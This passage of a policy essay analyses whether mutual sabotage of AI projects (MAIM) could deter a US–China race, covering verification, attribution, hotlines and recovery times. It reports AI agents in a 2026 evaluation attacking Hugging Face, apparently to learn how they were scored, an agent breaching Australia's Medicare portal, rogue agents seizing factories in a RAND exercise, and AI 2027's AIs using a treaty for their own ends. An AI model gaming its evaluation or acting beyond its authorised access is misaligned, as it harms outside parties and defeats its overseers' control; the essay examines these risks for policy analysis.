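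The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks offered as a model, would add little, because it allowed flights to take photographs from above and satellites already do this for data centres. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, and China never joined.

Checks on the chips themselves would reveal more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of who owned which chips, and ask for access to a site if it found discrepancies. In a more advanced version, the chips would use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without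 revealing the training process.

A rival could use such a system to learn roughly how much computation went into training, which photographs cannot show. The system would be worse at detecting a recursion, because automated research could consist of many small experiments and many copies of an existing model, with no single run large enough to declare. To catch that, the rules would also have to cover ordinary use, so inspectors would be examining everything the company did for its customers.

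Daley's historical example suggests how AI negotiations might go. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, partly because of this gap, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of data centres but leave out automated research.

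Daley mainly argues that progress on one verification problem can worsen another. More access gives more assurance but reveals more secrets. Restricting access protects secrets but leaves doubts, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer things from the records that the owner never meant to disclose.

The most ambitious attempt to escape this problem is to replace human inspectors with an AI system that both sides send to examine the code and records inside a site. It would report only whether the site complied, and the parties could then erase whatever else it had learned. Hendrycks and Khoja think that research on AI-assisted inspection is early but promising. Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet, and may not exist until projects have passed the thresholds the tools are supposed to guard.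 Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that an advanced AI would report honestly on the development of other advanced AIs. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AIs that broker a treaty between the two countries use it for their own purposes.

Inspection also requires both governments to agree. Daley thinks that the United States and China might accept limited monitoring if neither expected a small lead to last, since both would then gain from fewer surprises. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have no reason to give the laggard the warning it wanted. MAIM's proponents expect states to attack in that situation, so inspection would be hardest to arrange when they most need it.

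### Whether openness helps the attacker

Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley warns that access which reassures a rival can also show it vulnerabilities to exploit in a later crisis. For AI, much of this exposure has already happened. Anyone can find the location of most of the largest data centres, and public databases describe their buildings and power supplies, so an inspection agreement would add little to a list of targets. The danger is that inspectors would learn about a site's networks, its staff and where its owner keeps copies of important files.

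Proponents of MAIM regard some of this as desirable, because they want projects to stay open to sabotage. Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should therefore advise laboratories against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into them and disable them without missiles. On this view, someone who prefers the race should strengthen data centres and learn to spread training over many sites, which would make projects harder both to see into and to sabotage.

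Chip records might partly separate the information needed for monitoring from the information needed for sabotage, because they could show how an owner uses its chips without revealing how to reach them. This would be very useful to a rival that only wanted to prevent a recursion. A rival that meant to run its own recursion would want to know how to reach the chips, and if it was let in as an inspector, it could disable the other project and continue its own. The host government can't be sure which kind of rival it is letting in.

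## Can the victim tell who attacked, or whether it was attacked?

The owner of a failed training run has to find out whether anyone attacked it, who did, and whether a government intended the attack. MAIM's founding text gives mixed guidance on how easy this should be. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", but a paragraph later they recommend cyberattacks partly because unpredictable training runs provide "cover" for them.

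A government could in principle publish a policy of sabotage and hide each operation, as police forces announce that they use unmarked cars. The problem arises when a training run fails and its owner, who knows the policy, has to decide whether it was sabotaged.

### Deniable and traceable attacks

An attacker can expect little retaliation for a deniable attack. In the worked model, harsh and certain retaliation stopped even a reliable saboteur. If the victim names the attacker only one time in ten, the expected retaliation falls from 120 to 12, and the attack is worthwhile again. Secrecy can therefore make a threat of sabotage credible when it otherwise would not be.

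If a project's owner doesn't realize the project was attacked, the attack can't serve as the warning that Hendrycks and Khoja want an early attack to be. The owner takes the failure for bad luck, looks for a bug, changes something and starts another run.

Suspicion of sabotage could deter a project's owner even without a clear message from the attacker, but the owner may also suspect sabotage when a run fails for ordinary reasons. Suppose one training run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons, and the owner believes that a rival secretly ruins one run in ten. The owner should then put the chance that a disappointing run was sabotaged at 36 per cent. This estimate depends only on the owner's beliefs, so a rival that had announced its readiness to attack but never did so could face the same suspicion after every bug. The suspicion has some deterrent value because checking for sabotage takes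 time, as it does for DeepCent in *AI 2027*, but it also gives the owner a grievance even when no attack has happened.

An attack that shuts down a data centre's power plant leaves much less doubt. The victim knows someone wants the project stopped and often has a good idea who, and so do its generals, allies and voters. A government that might have put up with a hidden loss may then feel it has to respond.

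An attacker could try to send the victim a message without publicity by denying the attack in public and admitting it in private. It would have to prove its claim, because any third state could claim responsibility, and the proof might show the victim what to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches that would let several states halt a project together. Such a shutdown would leave little doubt about who was responsible, but the rivals would first have to agree on the switches.

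### Why denial needs less attribution

Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution because the victim has to know whom to punish. Deterrence by denial depends on it less, just as a good lock puts off burglars the householder could never identify. Attribution is also easier under MAIM, which is meant to deter the AI race itself, because a large data centre has an identifiable owner and location. The builder only has to believe that someone will stop its project. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect this if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable, so it matters little to the builder which rival would act.

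A stable standoff must also deter governments from attacking harmless projects. Fear of retaliation is one of the main things that would hold them back, but this is deterrence by punishment, which requires the victim to know who attacked. In the worked model, where the victim traces half of all attacks, a rival attacks a suspect project once it thinks the chance that the project is dangerous is above 21 per cent. That threshold rises to 42 per cent if the victim always traces attacks and falls to 4 per cent if it traces one in ten.

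### How long attribution has taken

Governments have usually named the attackers in large state cyberattacks eventually, but seldom quickly. The time this took varied across three attacks that the United States and Britain blamed on Russia.

| Attack | Began | Victims noticed | First formal blame from Washington or London |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Same day | February 2018 |
| Winter Olympics opening ceremony | February 2018 | Same day | October 2020 |
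| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | January 2021 |

NotPetya was destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world while posing as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days. The British and American governments formally did the same more than seven months after the attack, although the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had reached that conclusion by November 2017, about three months earlier. Governments can therefore identify an attacker months before they say so publicly.

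The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics left false clues about who they were. Britain said in 2020 that Russian military intelligence had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. A saboteur of an AI project could do the same, and could easily cast suspicion on whichever country was competing hardest with the victim.

Russian spies entered government networks through a tampered update that SolarWinds, an American software company, had unknowingly sent its customers. The tampering went undetected for about nine months because the intruders were stealing information and broke nothing, so nobody had a reason to look. Once a security company found it, American agencies took about three weeks to say that the culprit was probably Russian. Quiet degradation of a training run would fall between this case and NotPetya, since the victim would see the damage but not its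 cause. Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for this.

Delays like these matter more in an AI race than they did to the victims of NotPetya. If the lead is two or three months and a confident answer takes seven, the race may be over by the time the victim has one. The victim would have to choose between acting on suspicion and doing nothing.

### Does ambiguity restrain or inflame?

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that rival governments often detect each other's covert operations and keep quiet about them so that a war stays limited. The US government knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American aircraft in the Korean War, but said nothing because an outraged public might have demanded a wider war. Sabotage of AI projects could stay limited in the same way if the victim's government knew who was responsible and preferred not to say. If the victim can't explain a fault,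 the two governments can't reach this kind of tacit understanding.

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that a state that discovers foreign hackers in an important network often can't tell whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack, so it has reason to assume the worst. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on spying. Until something breaks, a project's owner may not be able to tell a spy checking for recursive self-improvement from a saboteur preparing to stop it.

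Uncertainty about the culprit can also embolden other potential attackers. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky modelled a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence of who struck. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts away from the others, who then become more aggressive too. They also found that better detection can weaken deterrence if it mainly reveals attacks that are hard to attribute. By the same logic, if the United States announced that it was ready to sabotage Chinese AI projects, it would be safer for Russia to sabotage them.

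Carson's cases concern governments that knew the truth and hid it from the public, so they support restraint only when the victim knows the truth. There is less reason to expect restraint from a victim that doesn't. It may hesitate for fear of hitting the wrong country, but it may also strike first at the country it already fears.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

American officials and analysts have tried out a decision of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

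In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The intelligence agencies couldn't say who was responsible, but the participants had to recommend a response anyway. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories for unknown reasons.

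In every run, the recommendations depended on whom the participants blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war that called for quick moves to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time.

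Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This is the most direct evidence in the exercises that ambiguity makes escalation more likely.

They did find some "no-regret options", steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But a state whose AI project is the target could regret isolating its data centres, because that would interrupt the training the saboteur wanted to stop.

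The participants asked for ways to find out quickly who owned or had launched an AI agent, and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Many thought the government would need AI companies' help because the companies have most of the expertise. The participants also wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand, for warnings about rogue AI.

The exercises are modest evidence of how governments behave. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, including only one of the 12 in the third run. RAND summarised the discussions instead of counting votes, and it chose the scenario partly to explore a loss of control, so the culprit was always going to be a rogue AI. The scenario was also easier than covert sabotage in one respect, because the 26 deaths made it clear that an attack had taken place.

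### Attacks that no government ordered

Since then, AI agents have broken into outside systems without any state intending it. On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

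Nine days is fast compared with NotPetya, but that speed depended on OpenAI, which could examine its own records, had no reason to fear a war with Hugging Face, and admitted what it found. Had the victim been a Chinese company, its investigators might have traced the attack to an American company's computers and stopped there. They would have identified the source correctly but wrongly concluded that the attack was deliberate. The evidence that nobody had ordered it would have been in OpenAI's files, and China would have had to take an American company's word for it.

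The scale would have made this harder to believe. Several hundred intruders working together look like a large, well-organised state operation, because until recently only a state could have staffed an operation of that size. An American denial would not have proved much either, since a guilty government would also blame a malfunction. Real accidents make that excuse more plausible, which helps a future saboteur as well as an innocent company.

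The Australian case took longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report 12 weeks later, on 10 September, and the news broke while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts with no political decision behind them. The Hugging Face attack had already raised that prospect, but a breach of a government's own systems is much closer to a dispute between states.

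Australia, an American ally, had good reason to accept that this was an accident. If the portal had been China's, and Chinese security staff had found the intruder in July, for weeks they would have had evidence that an American system was inside a government website, but no word from the United States. A report in September would then have looked like an admission forced by discovery. If Washington had by then declared that it was ready to sabotage Chinese AI projects, Beijing would have had little reason to believe the intrusion was an accident.

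### Hotlines and the US–China channel

Researchers from both countries have proposed rules for such cases. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued in September 2026 that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments would not use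 the term for different degrees of autonomy.

These rules would not identify an attacker, but if both governments kept them, a state that found an AI agent attacking its power grid could start by assuming that something had gone wrong. Protecting energy systems would also be hard to reconcile with MAIM, whose proponents prefer a cyberattack on a data centre's power plant to a missile strike.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

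A hotline call reporting an intrusion is believable if it comes before the victim has noticed, because a saboteur would be unlikely to reveal a hidden attack. Once the victim has found the intruder, the same call proves little, since a guilty government would make it too. The caller could support its account with laboratory records, but these may contain secrets that it wants to keep from a rival. A hotline is therefore most useful for accidents that the owner detects early, and of little use against deliberate covert sabotage, because the saboteur doesn't want to call.

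Existing crisis hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 about what Washington considered a Chinese spy balloon. In her account, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, adds that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little.

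At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is small because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

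Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements cannot be enforced or verified and would not restrain either country's AI development. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, the channel could be worth having even if it never stops a project. But it would do little to answer MAIM's critics, who ask how the victim of an apparent accident can be sure it wasn't sabotage.

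Officials have talked more since then. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, for the first time since Beijing announced in September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes this as the group's fourth meeting. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

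EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November, a week later, that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, details that matter for attribution. A government can also warn its rival only about what it knows, and in both of the 2026 cases the agents belonged to a private company. Unless companies have to report such intrusions at once, the other government's investigators may draw their conclusions before the warning arrives.

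Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would not have covered the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare, because no military was involved in either.

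## How long does sabotage set a project back?

In the worked model, an attack either stopped a project or achieved nothing. A real attack costs the victim time to repair the damage, even if the victim never learns who attacked it. The same delay can decide one race and make no difference to another, depending on how far ahead the project was and how much work it had left.

### Delay compared with lead

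*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes figures for August 2027 that allow a rough calculation. OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs 25 times as fast as it would without AI. DeepCent's runs 10 times as fast and is two months behind. Suppose an attack stops OpenBrain completely. If DeepCent's research speeds up as OpenBrain's did, it catches up in about two months. If DeepCent's pace stays the same, and OpenBrain had been working at full speed for the whole two months, DeepCent has to cover what would be 50 months of work without AI, which takes it five months. A stoppage of two to five months would therefore erase OpenBrain's lead, even though OpenBrain works two and a half times as fast as DeepCent.

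A shorter stoppage narrows OpenBrain's lead only briefly. If OpenBrain loses one month, DeepCent closes the gap by 10 months' worth of work. Once OpenBrain restarts, its lead grows by 15 months' worth of work each month, so it regains its earlier lead after 20 days. It will still finish a month later than it would have, but DeepCent can't overtake it unless China attacks again.

The effect of an attack also depends on how close the project is to completion. A project that needs another three years can lose three months and still compete. If it needs only three more weeks, a rival has just that long to notice and act, because bombing the data centre afterwards would destroy chips but not the finished model, which the owner could run elsewhere.

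Finally, how long a delay the attacker needs depends on what it wants. A rival that hopes to win has to delay the project for longer than the project's lead. One that fears superintelligence in anyone's hands only postpones the danger, so it has to use the time to reach an agreement or keep attacking.

### What recovers, and how fast

Software recovers fastest. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the weights of Agent-3, the model OpenBrain is using by spring 2027, take up about ten terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, so backups cost almost nothing. Developers also save the state of a training run at intervals because machines often fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a run on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, mostly because of hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.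 An attack that only crashes a run therefore causes a problem that developers already handle routinely.

Tampering causes a longer delay, since at worst the owner has to repeat the whole run. In *AI 2027*, training Agent-4 takes about three weeks on a large part of OpenBrain's chips, so repeating the run would use up about a third of a two-month lead. The owner also loses whatever time passes before anyone notices the fault, and there is no general figure for that.

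Automation makes losing staff matter less. In *AI 2027*, new security rules push out some of OpenBrain's employees in spring 2027, but this hurts the project only somewhat because AIs already do so much of the work. By then, most of the project's know-how is in the weights, which the company can copy.

A project that loses its chips but keeps its weights can do very little, because AI research is limited by computing power. AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Its research goes only 50 times faster because experiments have to wait for computing power. The wait for new chips varies with demand. UBS analysts reported in early 2024 that buyers of Nvidia's leading AI chip were waiting three to four months, down from eight to eleven. Those waits were for ordinary orders, whereas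 a sabotaged project would have to replace a whole data centre's worth of chips at once.

A government can speed up a sabotaged project's recovery by giving it other companies' chips. In *AI 2027*, the American plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of weaker companies would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, so the added chips could more than replace OpenBrain's own if an attack destroyed them. China has less to fall back on in the scenario. The guarded site at Tianwan holds 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, and DeepCent uses another 15 per cent elsewhere, so losing the site would leave DeepCent with a fifth of its chips. Even if it took over every other AI chip in China, it would have only about half of what it had before.

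Power equipment can take even longer. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, reported in 2024 that the average wait for a transformer had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks, and that the largest could take up to 210. But an owner can temporarily generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines.

Epoch AI used satellite photographs to time construction at two Chinese sites, where new buildings took 15 to 20 months. xAI says it turned an empty factory in Memphis into its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A victim that had chips and a suitable building might be running again in about four months, which is still twice OpenBrain's lead in August 2027.

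Attacks on files are likely to delay a project by days or weeks. Attacks on hardware can delay it by months or years, but only if the victim has no other chips to use. Most precedents for sabotage come from nuclear programmes, where equipment can't be copied the way files can.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, MAIM's model for covert sabotage, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Nobody publicly identified it until a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010, though the security company Symantec later found traces of an early version from 2007. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there.

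Experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost to Stuxnet. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in June 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, while some outside experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran in the end.

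The case is encouraging for saboteurs in one respect, because even a fraction of the officially estimated delay would be longer than a two-month lead. An AI project racing a close rival probably can't absorb such a delay, although a nuclear programme that lasts for decades can.

In other respects an AI project is a harder target. Iran had to build a replacement for every broken centrifuge while sanctions restricted what it could buy, but an AI developer can return to a saved copy of its model. The developer can also test the model during training, which gives it more chances to notice a fault. Once it finds the fault, the attackers may need a new way in, and they would need it within weeks, whereas Stuxnet's makers had years to prepare.

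### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991, so the raid is often described as a success.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, told CNN in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza had defected and was known for exaggerating,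 so his figures are less reliable than her account, but both indicate that Iraq expanded its weapons effort after the attack.

The raid thus delayed Iraq's easiest route to a bomb but made its government more eager to have one. An attack would motivate an undecided state more than one already racing as hard as it can, such as China in the last months of *AI 2027*. In early 2026 of that scenario, the Chinese leader is still suspicious of software companies and has not committed to AI. An American attack then could have persuaded him to side with Beijing's hawks.

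Iraq also lacked the expertise and equipment to replace a French reactor quickly. The United States and China both have experienced AI developers, many data centres and governments rich enough to start again at once. A physical strike would probably delay either country far less than the Osirak strike delayed Iraq.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. President Trump declared the enrichment sites "obliterated". Within days CNN reported an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. The Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought that Iran could be enriching uranium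 again within months.

These estimates came from governments and inspectors who had watched the programme closely for two decades. An attacker in an AI race would probably know less about its target, and might not know whether it had gained two weeks or a year. It would have to decide whether to attack again without knowing if it needed to.

Much of the uncertainty concerned the uranium Iran had enriched before the attacks. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons, when the attacks began. Inspectors could not establish afterwards where all of it was, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Enriched uranium resembles model weights in that it stores most of the work done to produce it, but weights are much easier to save from a strike because the owner can keep a copy abroad. The strikes also left the attackers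 with a less complete view of the programme, which would be a serious loss under MAIM.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, about eight months after the first strikes. Whatever other reasons they had, the first strikes had evidently not settled the matter. A state that relies on sabotage to stop a rival for good may have to keep repeating it.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

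Iran's response to the February attack is the closest precedent for a strike on an AI project, because its targets included data centres. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS (2026), told customers that something hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and started a fire, and that the fire service cut off the power. About 17 hours later, AWS lost power in a second zone in the Emirates and, at nearly the same time, in one in Bahrain. AWS then confirmed that drones had struck two of its buildings in the Emirates directly and that another had landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting did further damage in some places.

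AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a failure in one leaves the others working. It had designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, but two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, and customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files. The Bahrain region failed more slowly, becoming unavailable after AWS lost a second zone there in April, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story in The Times of Israel. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also hit the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed had been destroyed.

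AWS kept raising its estimate of the recovery time. The table combines its early notices with later ones reported in Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* and Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery is several hours away |
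| 2 March | It will take at least a day, and later that day: it will be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | It will take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the Emirates zones, is beyond recovery |
| Mid-November | Both incidents are still open |

*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, counted more than 130 AWS services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi in September and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each. Even this probably overstates the repairs, because the five services marked as restored in AWS's log for the Emirates are mostly ones that AWS runs worldwide, such as the system that directs internet traffic. AWS plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the attack.

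Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings. AWS said most had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. By 3 March it had changed its software so that customers in the Emirates could save and retrieve new files, although older files had to wait for repairs. Customers who had kept their data in only one place lost it for good. MongoDB, a database company that rents servers from AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers in Bahrain could not move their work elsewhere.

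A few drones thus put data centres out of action for more than eight months, four times OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*. But a frontier AI project might recover faster than Amazon did. Amazon had no rival to beat and could serve its customers from Europe, so it had little reason to hurry. It also had to consider the danger to engineers in a war zone, and it told customers that conditions there were unpredictable. A government that believed its survival was at stake would accept more danger and spend more money.

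A frontier project would be harder to move, though. Amazon had enough ordinary servers elsewhere to take in most of its Gulf customers, but nobody keeps a gigawatt of AI chips idle in case of attack. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI computing at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, replacing the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking would cost over $50 billion. The Journal also notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger than the buildings Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

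The strikes may also be delaying projects that Iran did not hit. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September. The Journal's sources link the Gulf's difficulties in attracting such projects to the war, but Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Fear of attack can deter private investors, but a government racing for dominance would not need their approval.

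### Could the victim simply start again?

Wildeford and Delaney's central argument against MAIM, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that a sabotaged project could start again. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move training to other facilities, spread it over many sites, or put its computers underground. A cyberattack alone might not stop AI development. They also argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a retaliatory strike is almost sure to succeed, while attacks on AI projects are largely theoretical.

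They also argue that a government that can't be confident of success has less reason to risk retaliation, so its threat to attack is hard to believe. They are less certain of this objection than of their others. In their view, MAIM clearly fails to match nuclear deterrence on red lines and visibility, but whether an attack would succeed is an open question.

The evidence from the Gulf supports the objection that a project can recover by moving to other facilities, but only for customers who had somewhere to go. In *AI 2027*, the United States can give OpenBrain other companies' data centres, while China has little beyond its one large site. The objection is therefore stronger against a threat to the United States than against a threat to China. This is a problem for MAIM, which needs the threat to work against both countries.

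Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips. This answers part of the objection, because a state that can destroy chips and prevent the owner from buying more can make a delay last. The United States already restricts which chips China can buy. China's main way to do something similar would be to act against Taiwan, a much larger step than hacking a data centre.

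They also value the threat because it slows projects that it fails to stop. How much that matters depends on how long the race lasts. A project slowed by 25 per cent, as DeepCent is at one point in *AI 2027*, loses two months of work in eight months. Dean expects Chinese sabotage to slow the United States by 5 per cent in December 2027, and at that rate losing two months would take more than three years. Steady harassment could therefore change the result of a race lasting several years, but is unlikely to change one that ends within months.

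The size of the lead matters just as much. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If both work at a similar pace, an attacker would have to stop US work for about six months to erase that lead. The damage to Amazon's buildings lasted longer than that, but most of its customers were able to resume work sooner.

### Hardening and dispersal

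Hendrycks and colleagues expect data centres to remain physically vulnerable. They write that nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. It would push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and leave less money for chips. The world's largest supercomputer would be hard to cool underground, and the site would be hard to enlarge if the owner later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and insiders could still sabotage it.

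The multiple of three to five has no cited source, but the direction is plausible. Multiplying the 15 and 20 months that Epoch AI measured in Inner Mongolia by three to five gives roughly four to eight years for an underground site. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling about every ten months, an underground site designed to match today's largest would open nearly four years from now, at the earliest, with less than a twentieth of the capacity of the largest then running. A state in a short race gains nothing from starting such a project, but one that expects a long race or fears ordinary wars may still want to. Reuters reported after the Iranian attacks that the Emirates were considering blast-resistant and underground buildings, and also spreading their planned AI complex over several places.

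Dispersing data centres is cheaper than burying them. In *AI 2027*, billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable lets OpenBrain's scattered campuses work almost as if they were in one place, so a missile that destroyed one would leave the rest running. But a dispersed network has a larger area to guard, and spies have more places to listen, especially where cables meet. The distance between sites also matters. Amazon's data-centre zones were separate enough to survive an ordinary fire or power cut, but Iranian drones could reach them all.

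Spreading a project across even a few sites can greatly weaken deterrence. In the worked model, the threat of sabotage deterred a race only if the project would fail more than 83 per cent of the time. Suppose the rival notices the project in time in 95 per cent of cases and has a 95 per cent chance of disabling any one site, but the project carries on as long as a single site survives. The project then fails 90 per cent of the time with one site, 86 per cent with two and 81 per cent with three, so racing becomes worthwhile at three sites even though each is as easy to disable as before. The example overstates the benefit of dispersal, because a project that had lost two of its three sites would be much slower.

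Defending against hackers is easier still. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain responds to the theft of Agent-2 by closing many of its fast internet connections, so that stealing its next model the same way would take over three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would slow its research relatively little. Both sides will therefore probably protect themselves against theft and cyberattack long before they can protect themselves against missiles, so cyberattacks, the form of sabotage that MAIM's proponents prefer, would be the first to stop working.

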